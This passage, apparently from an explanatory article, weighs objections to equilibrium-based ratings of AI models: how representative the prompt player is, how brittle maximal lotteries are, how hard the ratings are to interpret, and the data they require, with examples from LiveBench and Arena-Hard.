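Proponents can easily answer the first point. It doesn't matter that the models never interact, because the calculation needs only a table of comparisons and the equilibrium is a way to weight them. It would matter if the equilibrium were meant to predict which models people choose to act for them. The second point applies to any method that uses votes. An equilibrium rating protects against repeated prompts, but not against voters who overlook the same kind of error on every prompt.

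A more practical objection is that the prompt player needn't resemble real users. In the example with nine coding prompts, someone who spends 90% of their time on coding should choose A, but deviation ratings put C first. Marris and colleagues reply that an arena's average reflects whoever submits prompts, who may not be typical either. They also designed the prompt player to look for differences between models, not for prompts that every model fails. Their criticism of the arena average is fair, but it doesn't make the equilibrium weights a better estimate of what users need. Someone who knows their own mix of tasks can use it to weight the scores.

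*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) examines maximal lotteries, the voting rule that Lanctot and colleagues favour. The rule's equilibrium mixture can be brittle when the range of prompts or voters shifts, and it can favour models that look best overall but do much worse for particular groups. The paper proposes a more cautious version that did substantially better in the worst case.

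Equilibrium ratings are also harder to explain than averages. A rating of −0.15 means that a player would lose 0.15 by abandoning a hypothetical referee's lottery. Proponents answer that each rating can be split into contributions from particular prompts or opponents. On LiveBench, this split shows which tasks put each of the four leaders in first place. In the Arena-Hard study, it showed that comparisons with models from the same family contributed most to the ratings of the top three models, perhaps because developers release models that beat their own earlier ones. These breakdowns are useful, but an average over prompts can be split in the same way.

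The largest practical obstacle is that both methods need results for every model on every prompt, whereas an arena compares only two models on each. Marris and colleagues used LiveBench for this reason, and the Arena-Hard study replaced human voters with a model. Even one human vote per pair of models on each Arena-Hard prompt would take 68,000 votes, more than the arena data set that Xing started with.
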